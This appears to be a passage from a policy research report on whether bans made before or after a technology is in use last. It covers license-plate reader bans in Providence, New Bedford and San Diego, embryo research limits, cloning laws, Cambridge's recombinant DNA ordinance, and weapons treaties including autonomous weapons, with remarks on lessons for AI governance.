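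Mayor Brett Smiley has promised to veto the ban but had not done so by 7 December. The ban passed with nine votes, one short of the ten needed to override a veto, according to News Radio 920's *Mayor Promises Veto Of Council Ban Of Automated Reading Cameras* (2026).

The state's police chiefs' association supports the mayor, arguing that Providence's cameras help police all over Rhode Island because criminals cross city boundaries. When police departments share a network, a local ban also draws opponents from outside the city, and they could take their case to the state legislature. For now, though, the state is limiting readers. In October the governor indefinitely extended a statewide pause on installing new ones, which leaves existing cameras running.

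The New Bedford council had an easier task. When it overrode Mayor Jon Mitchell's veto, the city's contract had already expired and the cameras had been off since August, according to Focal News' *New Bedford City Council Overrides Mayor's Veto, Bans Flock License Plate Cameras* (2026). Mitchell had offered restrictions instead of a ban. Police had already used the readers, so the ban came late, but nobody had to switch anything off to comply.

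### What late bans gain and what they must overcome

Supporters of a ban adopted after wide use can point to local events. When San Francisco banned facial recognition, its supervisors relied on predictions and cases from elsewhere. San Diego's councillors could discuss an alleged abuse by their own police, and Albany's could hear from a colleague whose plate another agency had checked by mistake. Voters have also learned something about who bears the burdens, which is hard to learn where an advance ban has kept the technology out of use.

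Politicians may respond more to evidence that a tool is being abused than to evidence that it achieves little. New Orleans kept facial recognition after a year of searches had produced almost nothing, while two San Diego politicians who had defended plate readers stopped defending them within a day of the tracking story. These are only two cities, though, and opposition in San Diego had been building for months. Whitburn's main reason was fear of immigration raids. That fear might fade under another president, as the mood of 2020 did in New Orleans.

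A late ban takes away a tool that police are used to having. Mike Karbassi, a Fresno councillor, said he could not remove one that police had long used to solve violent crimes, and added, "I don't want that on me". A councillor who votes to ban an unused technology runs less risk of being held responsible for unsolved crimes. Plate readers probably also help police more often than facial recognition searches do, since almost every car displays a plate and reading it doesn't require judging whether two faces match. Carol Camlin, a professor who lives in Albany and a critic of the readers, told its council that there was no evidence they reduce crime overall. Even if she is right, they may still help to solve individual crimes, which is what police officers describe at hearings.

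A late ban also faces companies with money and customers to protect. They will probably resist a ban on all plate readers more than a city's decision to drop one supplier. If a city drops Flock, competitors such as Axon or Motorola may gain the business, so they have little reason to object, but a full ban threatens every supplier. This may be one reason cities end contracts much more often than they ban plate readers, although the simpler explanation is that a council only has to let a contract run out.

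These companies seem less likely than the Texas gas industry was to get state governments to override local bans, which is the usual way around them. In August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott, whose state had overridden Denton's fracking ban, barred state agencies from paying for Flock cameras, just before the Texas Tribune revealed that a state agency had quietly spent $30 million from a car insurance tax on such cameras. Three days later, Florida's transport department barred all plate readers from state highways, and several sheriffs then ended their own contracts. Smalley's account of both states suggests that distrust of the readers crosses party lines, which wasn't true of the distrust behind most facial recognition bans.

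### Whether late bans last

These bans are too new for anyone to know whether they will last. In early December 2026, New Bedford's was about two weeks old and Providence's was not yet law. No council has had to defend one through a rise in crime, a change of mayor or a well-funded campaign for repeal. It is also unclear whether police will evade the bans by asking a neighbouring department or a private Flock customer to run a search, as San Francisco officers did with facial recognition.

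San Diego's first shut-off is a discouraging precedent. Residents who had seen police use the streetlight cameras objected and got them shut off in 2020. Three years later the council approved a new system that added plate readers. The shut-off was not a permanent ban, though, so it shows only that switching off one system does not prevent the city from approving another.

New Hampshire offers a partial comparison because it outlawed most use of plate readers in the mid-2000s, when few American police had them. In 2016 the state let police use them but required them to delete each scan within three minutes unless the plate matched one on a wanted list. The ban lasted about a decade, and the rule that replaced it still prevents police from building a searchable history of everyone's movements. San Diego's council had to switch off 500 cameras to get rid of such a history.

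## Research limits set beyond what science could then do

San Diego's councillors had years of local experience with the cameras they switched off. Other legislators have sometimes banned experiments that no laboratory in the world could yet perform, much as AI companies later set thresholds at capabilities no model had. Britain's limit on growing human embryos and the first laws against cloning people both began this way. The halt to some genetic experiments in Cambridge, Massachusetts, is only a partial example. The technique already worked there, but Harvard had not yet built the laboratory it needed for the riskier uses.

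### The 14-day limit on human embryos

The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF) was born in England in 1978, and scientists could now keep human embryos outside the body and study them. The British government asked a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock what research to allow. Its 1984 report recommended permitting research for up to 14 days after fertilisation. At about that point a band of cells called the primitive streak appears, marking where the body will form, and the embryo can no longer split into twins. Warnock also wanted a rule that was easy to check, and said that "everyone can count up to 14", as quoted in BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (2026).

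The limit was partly a concession to researchers. In 1985 the House of Commons gave initial approval, by 238 votes to 66, to a bill that would have stopped all embryo research, but the bill ran out of time. In 1990 MPs voted 364 to 193 to allow the research, and the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act set the limit at 14 days or the appearance of the primitive streak, whichever came first. Embryos then survived in the laboratory for about a week at most, so the Act allowed almost all the research scientists could do at the time.

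The limit began to constrain research in 2016. Teams led by Magdalena Zernicka-Goetz at the University of Cambridge and Ali Brivanlou at Rockefeller University in New York kept embryos alive for 12 to 13 days by letting them attach to a dish roughly as they would to a womb. Both teams stopped because of the 14-day rule, although in New York it was only a professional guideline. Some scientists and ethicists immediately asked for a longer limit.

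The professional guidelines changed first. The International Society for Stem Cell Research had listed growing embryos past 14 days among the experiments nobody should do. In 2021 it took this off the list and recommended that countries discuss the issue with the public. The society did not propose a new limit, and its guidelines cannot override national law.

In late 2024 the British regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), recommended extending the legal limit. Researchers would apply project by project for permission to go beyond 14 days, up to a maximum of 28, according to Progress Educational Trust's *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*. The regulator's chief executive, Peter Thompson, confirmed that Parliament would also have to remove or change the reference to the primitive streak. Otherwise its appearance would still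 end most experiments at about two weeks, even if the Act allowed 28 days.

The latest British proposal goes slightly further. On 8 December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics (2026), an independent advisory body, recommended a maximum of 30 days so that researchers could study how the neural tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord, closes. Each project would have its own time limit, which the regulator would enforce as a licence condition. The Health Council of the Netherlands had proposed 28 days in 2023, in *The 14-day rule in the Dutch Embryo Act*. The Dutch government wants a public dialogue before it replies and expects to hold it in 2027, according to Progress Educational Trust's *The Dutch Embryo Act at a crossroads*.

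Ten years after the experiments in Cambridge and New York, the legal limit is still 14 days in Britain and the Netherlands, and no country is known to have lengthened a 14-day limit set in legislation.

One reason may be that few people want the change, and they have nothing to sell yet. Few laboratories can grow embryos for this long. Most of the patients who might benefit, through better IVF or fewer miscarriages, do not yet know that they would, like the future winners in Fernandez and Rodrik's model. The limit also has organised defenders. Right To Life UK, a campaign group, says that respondents to an earlier consultation by the regulator overwhelmingly opposed legal changes that would make the limit easier to lift. People who answer consultations are not a representative sample of the public, but they are the people most likely to write to an MP. A government that proposes amending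 the Act also cannot be sure what else MPs will use the bill for. When ministers last revised the Act, in 2008, MPs used the bill to force votes on lowering the time limit for abortion.

Anna Smajdor, an ethicist at the University of Oslo, is more sceptical about the rule. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body* (2026), she points out that it restricted scientists very little when Parliament adopted it, and that they began asking for an extension once they could see how to go beyond it. She wonders whether it was ever a moral constraint, or only a signal to the public that some things were off limits. She is right about the timing, but a purely symbolic rule would presumably not have lasted this long, and embryologists have spent a decade ending experiments they could have continued. Smajdor also doubts the promised medical benefits, because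 the scientists who predict them stand to gain from the change.

Researchers can now also study development past the 14-day limit by growing stem cells into structures that resemble embryos but do not come from fertilisation. Dutch law defines an embryo by its potential to develop into a human being, and nobody knows whether these models have that potential, because none has ever developed into one. A government bill that the Dutch lower house passed in June 2026 would apply the 14-day limit to the most complete models, while letting researchers create them for study. The bill would extend the limit to a technique that the limit's drafters did not foresee, even as the government considers relaxing it.

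### Cloning after Dolly

In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. They had put the cell's nucleus, which holds most of its DNA, into an egg whose own nucleus they had removed. The method had failed 276 times before it produced her. President Clinton barred federal money for cloning humans, and state legislators began writing bans. Many scientists thought human cloning was years away, but the Michigan Senate Fiscal Agency's *Prohibit Human Cloning* (1998) records a wish to stop anyone from attempting it.

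A doctor could implant a cloned embryo in a womb to produce a baby, or a scientist could take stem cells from it after a few days and grow tissue that matches a patient. Hardly any patients or doctors wanted to clone babies, but growing matched tissue became attractive after November 1998, when researchers in Wisconsin reported isolating stem cells from human embryos.

California passed the first American cloning ban in 1997, to last five years. The law defined cloning as moving the nucleus of a human cell into a human egg in order to start a pregnancy, according to The New Atlantis' *Appendix* on state cloning laws. Cloning for stem cells therefore stayed legal, although newspapers often described the law as a ban on all human cloning.

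Michigan's law, passed in 1998 with no end date, was much broader. It banned producing a human embryo by cloning for any purpose, with penalties of up to ten years in prison and fines of up to $10 million. Critics warned that it might discourage research on regenerating tissue. Supporters replied that the law allowed all research it did not specifically prohibit. The prohibited research included cloning embryos to obtain stem cells.

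Both states defined cloning by the technique that had produced Dolly, which left gaps. California's law mentioned only human eggs, but in November 1998 a Massachusetts company, Advanced Cell Technology, announced that it had put the nucleus of a human cell into a cow's egg. California closed this gap in 2002 by adding the words "or nonhuman". Neither state's definition covered splitting an embryo to make twins, because splitting does not involve moving a nucleus. Researchers in Washington had already split human embryos in 1993. The California Health and Safety Code, as amended in 2002, lets the state's health department update the description of the forbidden procedures, so the legislature does not have to vote each time someone invents a new one.

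California had also planned for its ban to expire. The 1997 law required an expert committee to report by the end of 2001, which gave legislators a full year to decide what to do next, as the Stanford law professor Henry Greely explained in testimony to the US Senate (2002). The committee recommended permanently banning cloning for birth and allowing cloning for research under regulation, according to California Healthline's *Panel Recommends Legislation Banning Reproductive Cloning But Allowing Therapeutic Cloning*. The legislature followed both recommendations in 2002. California's later ban on facial recognition in body cameras lapsed, but the police had opposed that ban, while almost nobody defended cloning babies.

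Patients and researchers who had defended stem cell research then got the state to pay for it. In 2004 California's voters approved $3 billion for the field, after a campaign led by Robert Klein, a property developer whose son had diabetes. The money could fund cloning to produce stem cells but not cloning to produce a baby.

A 1978 Michigan law outlawed research that destroys embryos, twenty years before anyone isolated human embryonic stem cells. As a result, scientists there could work only with stem cells created out of state. Sean Morrison, who directed a stem cell centre at the University of Michigan, told Inside Higher Ed that the state would jail people for research that other states paid for. In 2006 Gretchen Whitmer, then a state senator, introduced a bill to lift the research ban and revise the legal definition of cloning (MichiganVotes' *2006 Senate Bill 1345*). The bill went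 to committee and did not become law.

Supporters of the research went to the voters instead, with a narrower proposal. In November 2008 Michigan amended its constitution to let scientists use embryos left over from fertility treatment. The measure won by 2,521,026 votes to 2,271,083, according to the Mackinac Center's *Proposal 08-2*. The amendment's opening sentence leaves the state's ban on human cloning unchanged. The campaigners presumably feared that the word "cloning" would lose them a close vote. Michigan therefore never distinguished cloning for birth from cloning for stem cells, and both remain illegal there.

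By then scientists had less reason to fight over Michigan's ban on cloning human embryos. In 2006 and 2007 Shinya Yamanaka's laboratory in Kyoto showed how to turn ordinary adult cells, first from mice and then from people, into cells much like embryonic stem cells, without an egg or an embryo. This reduced the demand for cloned embryos before a team in Oregon first obtained stem cells from one in 2013. Most laboratories were using Yamanaka's method by that time.

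Some demand for the banned research remains. Dutch law has forbidden creating embryos for research since 2002, a ban the government called temporary at the time. The lower house voted in December 2025 to lift it, and the bill is now before the Senate. According to a September 2026 letter from the Ministry of Health, Welfare and Sport to the Senate, the bill would also let doctors make an embryo by transferring a nucleus, to obtain stem cells matched to a particular patient, if no other treatment would do. Altering the heritable DNA of an embryo intended for pregnancy would stay illegal.

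In the US Congress, the argument about stem cells prevented a national ban on cloning to produce a baby. The House voted in July 2001 to ban all human cloning. Many senators wanted to protect cloning for research, but supporters of the House bill would not accept a ban that left it legal, and the Senate passed neither version. The United States still has no federal law against cloning a person. An advance ban can fail even when almost nobody defends the thing it forbids, if its sponsors insist on also banning something that other people want.

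There is still no campaign by patients or clinics to legalize cloning for birth. Clonaid, a company founded by a religious sect, announced a cloned baby in December 2002 but never produced evidence of one. Scientists in Shanghai reported the birth of two cloned monkeys in 2018, so the technical obstacle is smaller than it was in 1997. These bans have lasted for over twenty years, but hardly anyone has tested them.

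### Gene-splicing in Cambridge, Massachusetts

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined together from different sources, often to put a gene from one species into bacteria. In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to postpone some of these experiments in case they created dangerous organisms. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which pays for much American medical research, issued safety guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines ranked laboratories from P1, which needed few precautions, to P4, which had air locks and showers.

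Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory, where air pressure would keep germs from drifting out, but several of its biologists objected. Cambridge's mayor, Alfred Vellucci, learned of the plan from a newspaper article in June and called public hearings. Vellucci enjoyed fighting Harvard and had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard for parking, as Scheffler (2025) recounts in *Asilomar Goes Underground*. But he also represented people who lived next to factories and had seldom had a say in where those factories were built.

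On 7 July 1976 the council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month "good faith" halt. Scheffler describes it as covering all recombinant DNA work, but Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976) complains that it covered only P3 and P4 experiments and that other work at Harvard and MIT went on. *Current Opinion* was written at the time by activists who wanted a wider halt, so they had every reason to notice what this one left out. By their account, the halt banned the riskier experiments in advance, but not the technique as a whole.

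The narrow vote is unsurprising, because the technology already had local defenders. Harvard and MIT had laboratories, grants and Nobel prizewinners. They also had help from Paul Berg, the Stanford biochemist who had led the call for caution in 1974. Five days before the vote, he wrote to the council about the benefits he expected for medicine. By contrast, Boston and Somerville later banned police facial recognition with no votes against, when their police were not using it.

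The council also created a review board of residents, none of them a working research scientist. Its members included a nun who worked as a nurse, a clerk at a typewriter ribbon company and a former mayor. They met twice a week for about four months and heard both sides. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* counts 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and 25 hours of deliberation. The council extended the halt by another three months while the board worked.

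The board unanimously allowed the research to go ahead under rules slightly stricter than the federal ones. Lobbying does not adequately explain this decision. According to the board's report, its members never considered whether the universities would lose money or staff, because they had no stake in either. The scientists' skill in presenting their case may have swayed the members, but they had also listened to scientists who opposed the work.

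On 7 February 1977 the Cambridge city council rejected Vellucci's amendment for a complete ban, then passed an ordinance 9 to 0 (Dalton, in *City Council Approves DNA Research*). The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) required laboratories to train their staff, write a safety manual and investigate unusual illnesses among workers. P3 experiments had to use bacteria bred to survive poorly outside the laboratory. A city committee reviewed every proposal. Violations carried a fine of $200 a day, and the health commissioner could also close the laboratory.

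The Cambridge ordinance kept an outright ban only on experiments for which the federal guidelines required a high-containment (P4) laboratory. In 1978 the Harvard biologist Walter Gilbert was trying to get bacteria to make human insulin, and the guidelines required a P4 laboratory for work with the human gene, so he took a team to a British military laboratory at Porton Down. Soon afterwards the NIH relaxed its guidelines, and much of this work no longer needed such high containment. Because Cambridge had defined the banned experiments by their federal classification, the ban then covered fewer experiments without a council vote, although the city's committee still had to approve any experiment that moved to a lower level.

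Part of the ban remains in force. The City of Cambridge's *Recombinant DNA Technology* (2022), a posted version of its 1993 ordinance, forbids recombinant DNA work that needs the highest level of containment, now called BL4. No one is known to have pressed the city to allow such work. Across the river, Boston University wanted a BL4 laboratory and received permission to use one in 2017, after years of lawsuits and protests. Cambridge's ban might have faced a harder test if the university had owned a suitable site in Cambridge.

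### The industry that grew under the ordinance

By 1980 companies wanted to use recombinant DNA too. Biogen, which Gilbert had helped found, planned to move into East Cambridge. It said it would be happy to follow the federal guidelines, which did not bind private firms without federal grants. In 1981 the council voted 8 to 1 to extend its rules to large-scale commercial work, with only Vellucci opposed, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends Regulations on DNA*. Companies had to accept annual inspections and share the cost of enforcement.

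In June 1982, a technician at Biogen poured five gallons of engineered bacteria down a sink while the company was negotiating to work at a hundred times the permitted scale. Its president had to sample water from nearby sewers and answer questions from the city. Biogen stayed, and many other companies followed. Even Vellucci changed his mind, saying at Biogen's opening that recombinant DNA did not frighten him as long as it paid taxes. About 130 biotechnology firms now hold permits in Cambridge, according to Cambridge Day (2026), and nobody has linked a public health crisis to the research.

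Scheffler argues that the rules helped the industry. A company that built a laboratory in a town without rules could face an angry public meeting after spending the money, while in Cambridge it knew what the city would require. Banks and property developers also valued that certainty. Feldman and Lowe (2008), in *Consensus from Controversy*, likewise credit the ordinance with anchoring the industry. By 2024, ninety communities around Boston had rules of their own.

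This is plausible, but the presence of Harvard and MIT is an obvious alternative explanation. Biogen's founders included professors from both, who would probably have wanted a laboratory nearby anyway. The safer conclusion is that strict rules did not drive the industry away. Once companies had trained staff and built laboratories to meet the rules, they had less reason to oppose them, as Coate and Morris would predict.

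### When demand was not enough

Across the three cases, legislators reopened only the questions that researchers or companies cared about, and they did not always change the law as a result.

| What the rule forbade | Who later wanted it | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Growing embryos past 14 days (Britain, Netherlands) | Embryologists | Forbidden, with extensions proposed |
| Cloning for birth (California) | No organised group | Forbidden permanently |
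| Cloning for stem cells (Michigan) | Some stem cell researchers | Forbidden |
| Research on leftover IVF embryos (Michigan) | Researchers and patients | Allowed since 2008 |
| P3 gene-splicing (Cambridge) | Harvard and MIT | Allowed with conditions since 1977 |
| Gene-splicing at the highest containment (Cambridge) | Gilbert's team in 1978, nobody known since | Forbidden, but for fewer experiments |

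The opponents of the two rules that changed most had a direct way to change them. Harvard and MIT needed five votes on a city council, and the halt they opposed was going to expire anyway. Michigan's researchers could bypass a reluctant legislature by collecting signatures. British embryologists can get their limit changed only by an Act of Parliament, and they have been waiting since 2016. An organized group of opponents seems to be necessary for undoing a research limit but not sufficient.

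Substitutes also weakened the pressure on these limits. Yamanaka's cells gave researchers much of what they had wanted from cloning. Embryo models may give them some of what they want from studying embryos after day 14, although the Dutch health minister does not expect the models to replace all research on embryos. Fracking companies and Uber had no comparable substitute for access to a town's gas or passengers.

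Moral judgement could explain some of the pattern just as well as demand does. Most people object more to a cloned baby than to a dish of cloned cells, and a P4 experiment is by definition more hazardous than a P3 one, so the activities that stayed forbidden were often the ones that worried people most. The risks could also limit demand. Infertile couples might have campaigned for cloning, but after 276 failures with sheep, no responsible doctor could offer it to them.

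## Weapons banned before use: which bans held

Weapons treaties are a harder test of whether a ban made before use will last than any city ordinance. A government at war may lose soldiers or territory by obeying a weapons ban, and no court can force it to comply. By contrast, hardly anyone has wanted to break the bans on cloning a baby.

### Bombs dropped from balloons

In 1899 delegates from 26 countries met at The Hague to agree on laws of war. They also adopted three declarations on weapons. One banned expanding bullets, which Britain already made. The other two banned dropping bombs from balloons and firing shells filled with poison gas. These two were bans in advance, because no army relied on either weapon.

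Balloons had a poor record as weapons. When Austria sent explosive balloons over Venice in 1849, some blew back and exploded above the Austrians, according to the Lieber Institute's *Modern Attack Balloons and the 1907 Hague Balloons Declaration* (2026). Captain Crozier, an American delegate in 1899, argued that balloons were so inaccurate that their bombs might hit bystanders without helping the attacker. But he expected the technology to improve, and proposed that the ban last only five years.

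The declaration expired in September 1905, and nothing replaced it for two years. By the time a second conference met in 1907, France and Germany had steerable airships and Russia was building more, while Britain and the United States had almost none. Of the 44 countries represented, 27 signed a renewal, but France, Germany, Russia, Italy and Japan did not. According to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Declaration prohibiting the discharge of projectiles and explosives from balloons* (1907), only 15 of the 27 had ratified it by the start of the First World War. Britain and the United States were the only great powers among those 15.

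The conference accepted a different rule, proposed by France. The laws of war already forbade attacks on undefended towns, and the new text forbade them "by any means whatsoever". Countries with airships could agree to this because it restricted their targets but let them keep the weapon.

The renewed declaration applied only when all the countries in a war had joined it. Italy had not joined. In March 1912, during its war with Turkey in Libya, newspapers reported that a bomb from an Italian airship had killed four civilians. *The Use of Balloons in the War Between Italy and Turkey*, an editorial comment in the *American Journal of International Law*, concluded that the declaration bound neither side, but that the rule on undefended towns bound both. Germany had not joined either, and its airships began bombing British towns in January 1915.

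The declaration was to last until the end of a third peace conference, which never met, so on paper it still binds Britain, China and the United States. But the US War Department announced in 1942 that the declaration "is not binding and will not be observed". In the Lieber Institute article, the US Air Force lawyer Ted Richard urges the United States to withdraw formally. Almost everyone had lost interest in attack balloons, but Ukraine has been sending cheap balloons with explosives and attack drones into Russia, and Richard thinks the United States may want to do something similar.

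### Gas shells

The other advance ban of 1899 was a promise not to use "projectiles the object of which is the diffusion of asphyxiating or deleterious gases". It restricted only use, so countries could still develop such shells. The political scientist Richard Price, interviewed in BackStory's *The Thin Red Line*, calls the declaration "almost a throwaway", because delegates reasoned that nobody had the weapon. The United States refused to join. Its naval delegate, Alfred Mahan, saw no logic in forbidding armies to choke men with gas while allowing navies to drown hundreds with a torpedo.

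By early 1915 the war in France had become a stalemate that ordinary artillery could not break. On 22 April German troops near Ypres opened cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas into the opposing trenches. *The Moral Status of Chemical Weapons* (Mattox, 2020) recounts Germany's argument that this was legal because a cylinder is not a projectile. The declaration had banned gas only when delivered by projectile, much as the first cloning laws defined cloning by the technique that produced Dolly. Both sides were soon firing gas shells as well, which the declaration plainly forbade, and each justified this by pointing to the other. Gas caused about 1.29 million casualties during the war, roughly 93 per cent of whom survived.

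The ban may have delayed some of this. The notes to Price's *A genealogy of the chemical weapons taboo* (1995) report that France at first forbade its troops to fire shells filled with phosgene, a gas deadlier than chlorine, and allowed it only when the situation at Verdun became critical in February 1916. The head of the French chemical service later said that France had waited for Germany to fire something comparable. Price advises caution about such accounts because the people who gave them had reasons to make their own side look reluctant.

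Price nevertheless argues that the broken declaration helped create the later taboo on chemical weapons. In *The World's Red Line* (2013), he observes that people objected to most weapons only when armies used them in certain ways, such as against civilians, but any use of gas caused controversy, even against soldiers. He thinks this was largely because international law had condemned gas shells before anyone fired one. In 1925 governments agreed in the Geneva Protocol not to use poison gas in war, however they delivered it.

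The taboo then affected military budgets. When American officers asked for money to prepare for gas warfare, Price told BackStory, President Roosevelt replied that the country was not supposed to use gas. American and German officers each concluded that the other side was probably better equipped and that starting a gas war would be unwise. Neither country used gas on the battlefield in the Second World War, and American senators later cited Hitler's restraint as evidence of how terrible the weapon must be. Violators' attitudes also changed. Germany had defended gas in the First World War as more humane than shells, while Iraq, which used it against Iran in the 1980s, denied doing so.

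Other causes also contributed. Price accepts that Hitler held back mainly because he feared retaliation. Italy used gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s, and Japan used it in China, against opponents who could not reply in kind. Price answers that in scores of other wars, a country with chemical weapons faced one without them and still did not use them. The aversion to poison is also much older than 1899, and that year's conference banned poisoned weapons without any real debate.

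The conference that adopted the 1899 gas declaration also adopted the balloon declaration, but no taboo on bombing from the air followed. Price thinks civilians grew used to bombing because it became routine, whereas gas rarely reached them and stayed frightening. If so, condemning a weapon early is not enough to create a taboo. The gas declaration probably mattered because armies later had other reasons to avoid gas, which gave the stigma time to grow.

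The stigma also faced opposition from a lobby that had not existed in 1899. After the war, the US Army had a Chemical Warfare Service, whose officers wanted to keep their jobs, and the chemical industry had an interest in supplying it. In 1926 the American Legion, the main veterans' organisation, called gas "one of the most humane weapons of warfare". Together they kept the Senate from ratifying the Geneva Protocol, which the United States did not join until 1975.

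### Blinding lasers

Soldiers use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, and these lasers can injure eyes by accident. By the early 1990s some armies were also developing lasers to aim at an enemy's eyes or optical sights. The US Army's Laser Countermeasure System, which fitted on a rifle, was close to limited production by 1995. That year a Chinese company was advertising a portable laser, the ZM-87, for export, and listed injuring enemy eyes among its uses. But no army had used these weapons widely.

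Sweden and Switzerland had been calling for a ban on blinding lasers since 1986, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had brought together doctors and weapons experts to study the likely injuries. The United States opposed a ban until September 1995, when the Defense Department renounced lasers designed to blind people permanently. In October governments adopted a protocol against such weapons, and the Pentagon cancelled its rifle laser. China joined the protocol in 1998.

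The protocol requires armies to give up very little. It forbids them to use or transfer lasers specifically designed to permanently blind people who are looking with the naked eye or through ordinary glasses. An army may still use a laser against a tank's optical sights, even if it blinds the gunner looking through them. It may also keep its laser rangefinders and use dazzlers, which blind people for a few moments. American troops in Iraq began using dazzlers at checkpoints in 2006 to stop drivers who ignored other warnings. The protocol also does not forbid governments to build or store the banned lasers.

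There is no confirmed case of an army using a purpose-built blinding laser in battle since then. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) cites the protocol as proof that "taking action early pays off". A more cautious explanation is that armies gave up little by obeying the ban. A soldier who can see an enemy well enough to blind him can usually shoot him, and dazzlers serve many of the other purposes of a blinding laser. Armies also had reason to fear the spread of cheap blinding lasers, because pilots are expensive to train and easy to blind. No government has explained a decision not to use these weapons, so it is hard to say how much the protocol added to these reasons. It did, however, coincide with the end of the American programme, which the army had wanted to continue.

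### Autonomous weapons: from first talks to wartime use

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person choosing each one. Some defensive weapons, such as the ship-mounted guns that shoot down incoming missiles, have worked this way for decades. Campaigners were more worried about machines that would hunt people. Armies did not yet have such machines in 2013, when the UN Human Rights Council debated the subject. Talks began in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty that includes the laser protocol.

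By May 2023, after nearly ten years of talks on autonomous weapons, a group of government experts had produced only a framework of non-binding limits, according to the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2023). Later that year, 164 countries supported a UN General Assembly resolution on these weapons. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, set 2026 as the deadline for starting treaty negotiations.

Meanwhile, Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 gave armies a strong reason to want more autonomy. Small attack drones became one of the war's main weapons, and both sides learned to jam the radio link between a drone and its pilot. A drone that can finish an attack without the link is much more useful than one that crashes when it loses the link. Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, uses the drone war to illustrate how competition can move faster than diplomacy, since both sides rapidly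 increased production and use of drones while the talks continued.

It is less clear how many of these weapons choose their own targets. In a 2026 paper, the ICRC calls autonomous weapons "already a reality" and says they are spreading fast. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), activists say that drones able to strike independently have appeared in a few cases, but armies have not deployed them widely. These accounts may differ partly because they define autonomy differently. A drone that follows a vehicle its pilot has picked is less autonomous than one that searches an area and picks a vehicle itself, though the software for the first is a step towards the second.

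The ICRC wants rules that would ban autonomous weapons whose effects are unpredictable and those that target people directly. The rules would allow other autonomous weapons but limit the kinds of target they could attack, and where and for how long they could operate. Missile defences on ships would presumably still be allowed.

At the convention's review conference in Geneva in November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding protocol. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 countries that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. But the convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so any of them can block a proposal. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing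 law was sufficient.

In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) describes how the text weakened on the last night. At about two in the morning, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions" was gone. Løvold's publisher, Lex International, campaigns for a treaty, but the final decision matches his account. The experts have 2027 and 2028 to write a text, and governments will decide only after that whether it should be binding. The Swiss diplomat who chaired the conference called this a significant step forward, given the consensus rule.

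The consensus rule cannot be the whole explanation, because governments adopted the laser protocol under the same convention and rule. The United States gave up one small programme in 1995, whereas in 2026 it and Russia would have had to limit a technology that both are developing and that Russia wants for a war it is fighting. Relations between the great powers were also much better in 1995, which would have made any agreement easier.

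Supporters could now negotiate a treaty without the countries that object, as others did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Both weapons had already been widely used, and neither the United States nor Russia joined either treaty. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have since left the landmine treaty because they fear a Russian attack.

### What comparative studies found

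Matthijs Maas compiled a list of technologies, many of them weapons, that people had envisaged and then delayed or abandoned. He found motives ranging from cost and bureaucratic rivalry to public pressure and treaty commitments. Because he searched for cases of restraint, his list shows that restraint happens but not how often it fails. He credits treaties with ending the American weather-control programme of the Vietnam War, but the United States stopped seeding clouds there in 1972, five years before governments signed the treaty against it.

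Maas finds that countries held back more easily when a technology took a long time to develop and had no profitable uses along the way, when a single institution controlled the work, or when the public disliked it. He considers these conditions weak or absent for AI, which earns money at every stage and has many developers.

In 2023 the research group AI Impacts examined whether people ever pass up a technology with large benefits. It published case studies of nuclear power, geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate) and trials that infect volunteers to test vaccines, and argued that people had held back from all three. None of these is a weapon, and nuclear power was already in wide use when many countries turned against it. The studies are therefore evidence against the idea that people always build technologies with large benefits, but they provide little evidence about how long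 an advance ban lasts.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), written for the think tank Center for a New American Security, Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth compare successful and failed attempts to control weapons. They conclude that success depends on how desirable and how feasible control is. A ban is desirable to governments if the weapon seems horrible and offers little military advantage. It is feasible if the rule is clear, countries can check that others are obeying it, and few countries need to agree. They think a ban on all military AI would fail on these criteria but that narrower agreements might succeed. Their comparison is qualitative, and they may be judging a weapon's value with hindsight, since a weapon that armies gave up will tend to look less valuable than one they kept.

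The blinding laser protocol does well on desirability and clarity but has no inspections. A ban on autonomous weapons would be hard to verify, because the same drone can be remotely piloted or autonomous depending on its software, and an inspector could not tell which from the outside.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to give advice about AI. Hatz searched academic databases and the web for English-language publications, followed up their references, and excluded works that did not discuss a nuclear case or made no recommendation for AI, so most authors in the sample already thought the comparison worth making. Hatz concludes that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, for example by showing why a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

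Before the atomic bomb existed, the physicist Leó Szilárd tried to persuade colleagues to keep research on nuclear fission secret. Katja Grace, whose work is in Hatz's sample, judged in 2015 that this had limited or ambiguous success. After the war, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear work under an international body. Boudreaux and colleagues, also in Hatz's sample, argue that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. Proposals for international AI agreements could face the same objection if they keep one country ahead.

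In a working paper, Dasdan compares AI with successful cases of arms control and rates AI as less favourable for agreement on most of eight dimensions. The ratings are one author's judgement. The comparison also cannot show which dimensions matter, because it includes only successes, and failed agreements may have scored just as well on some of them.

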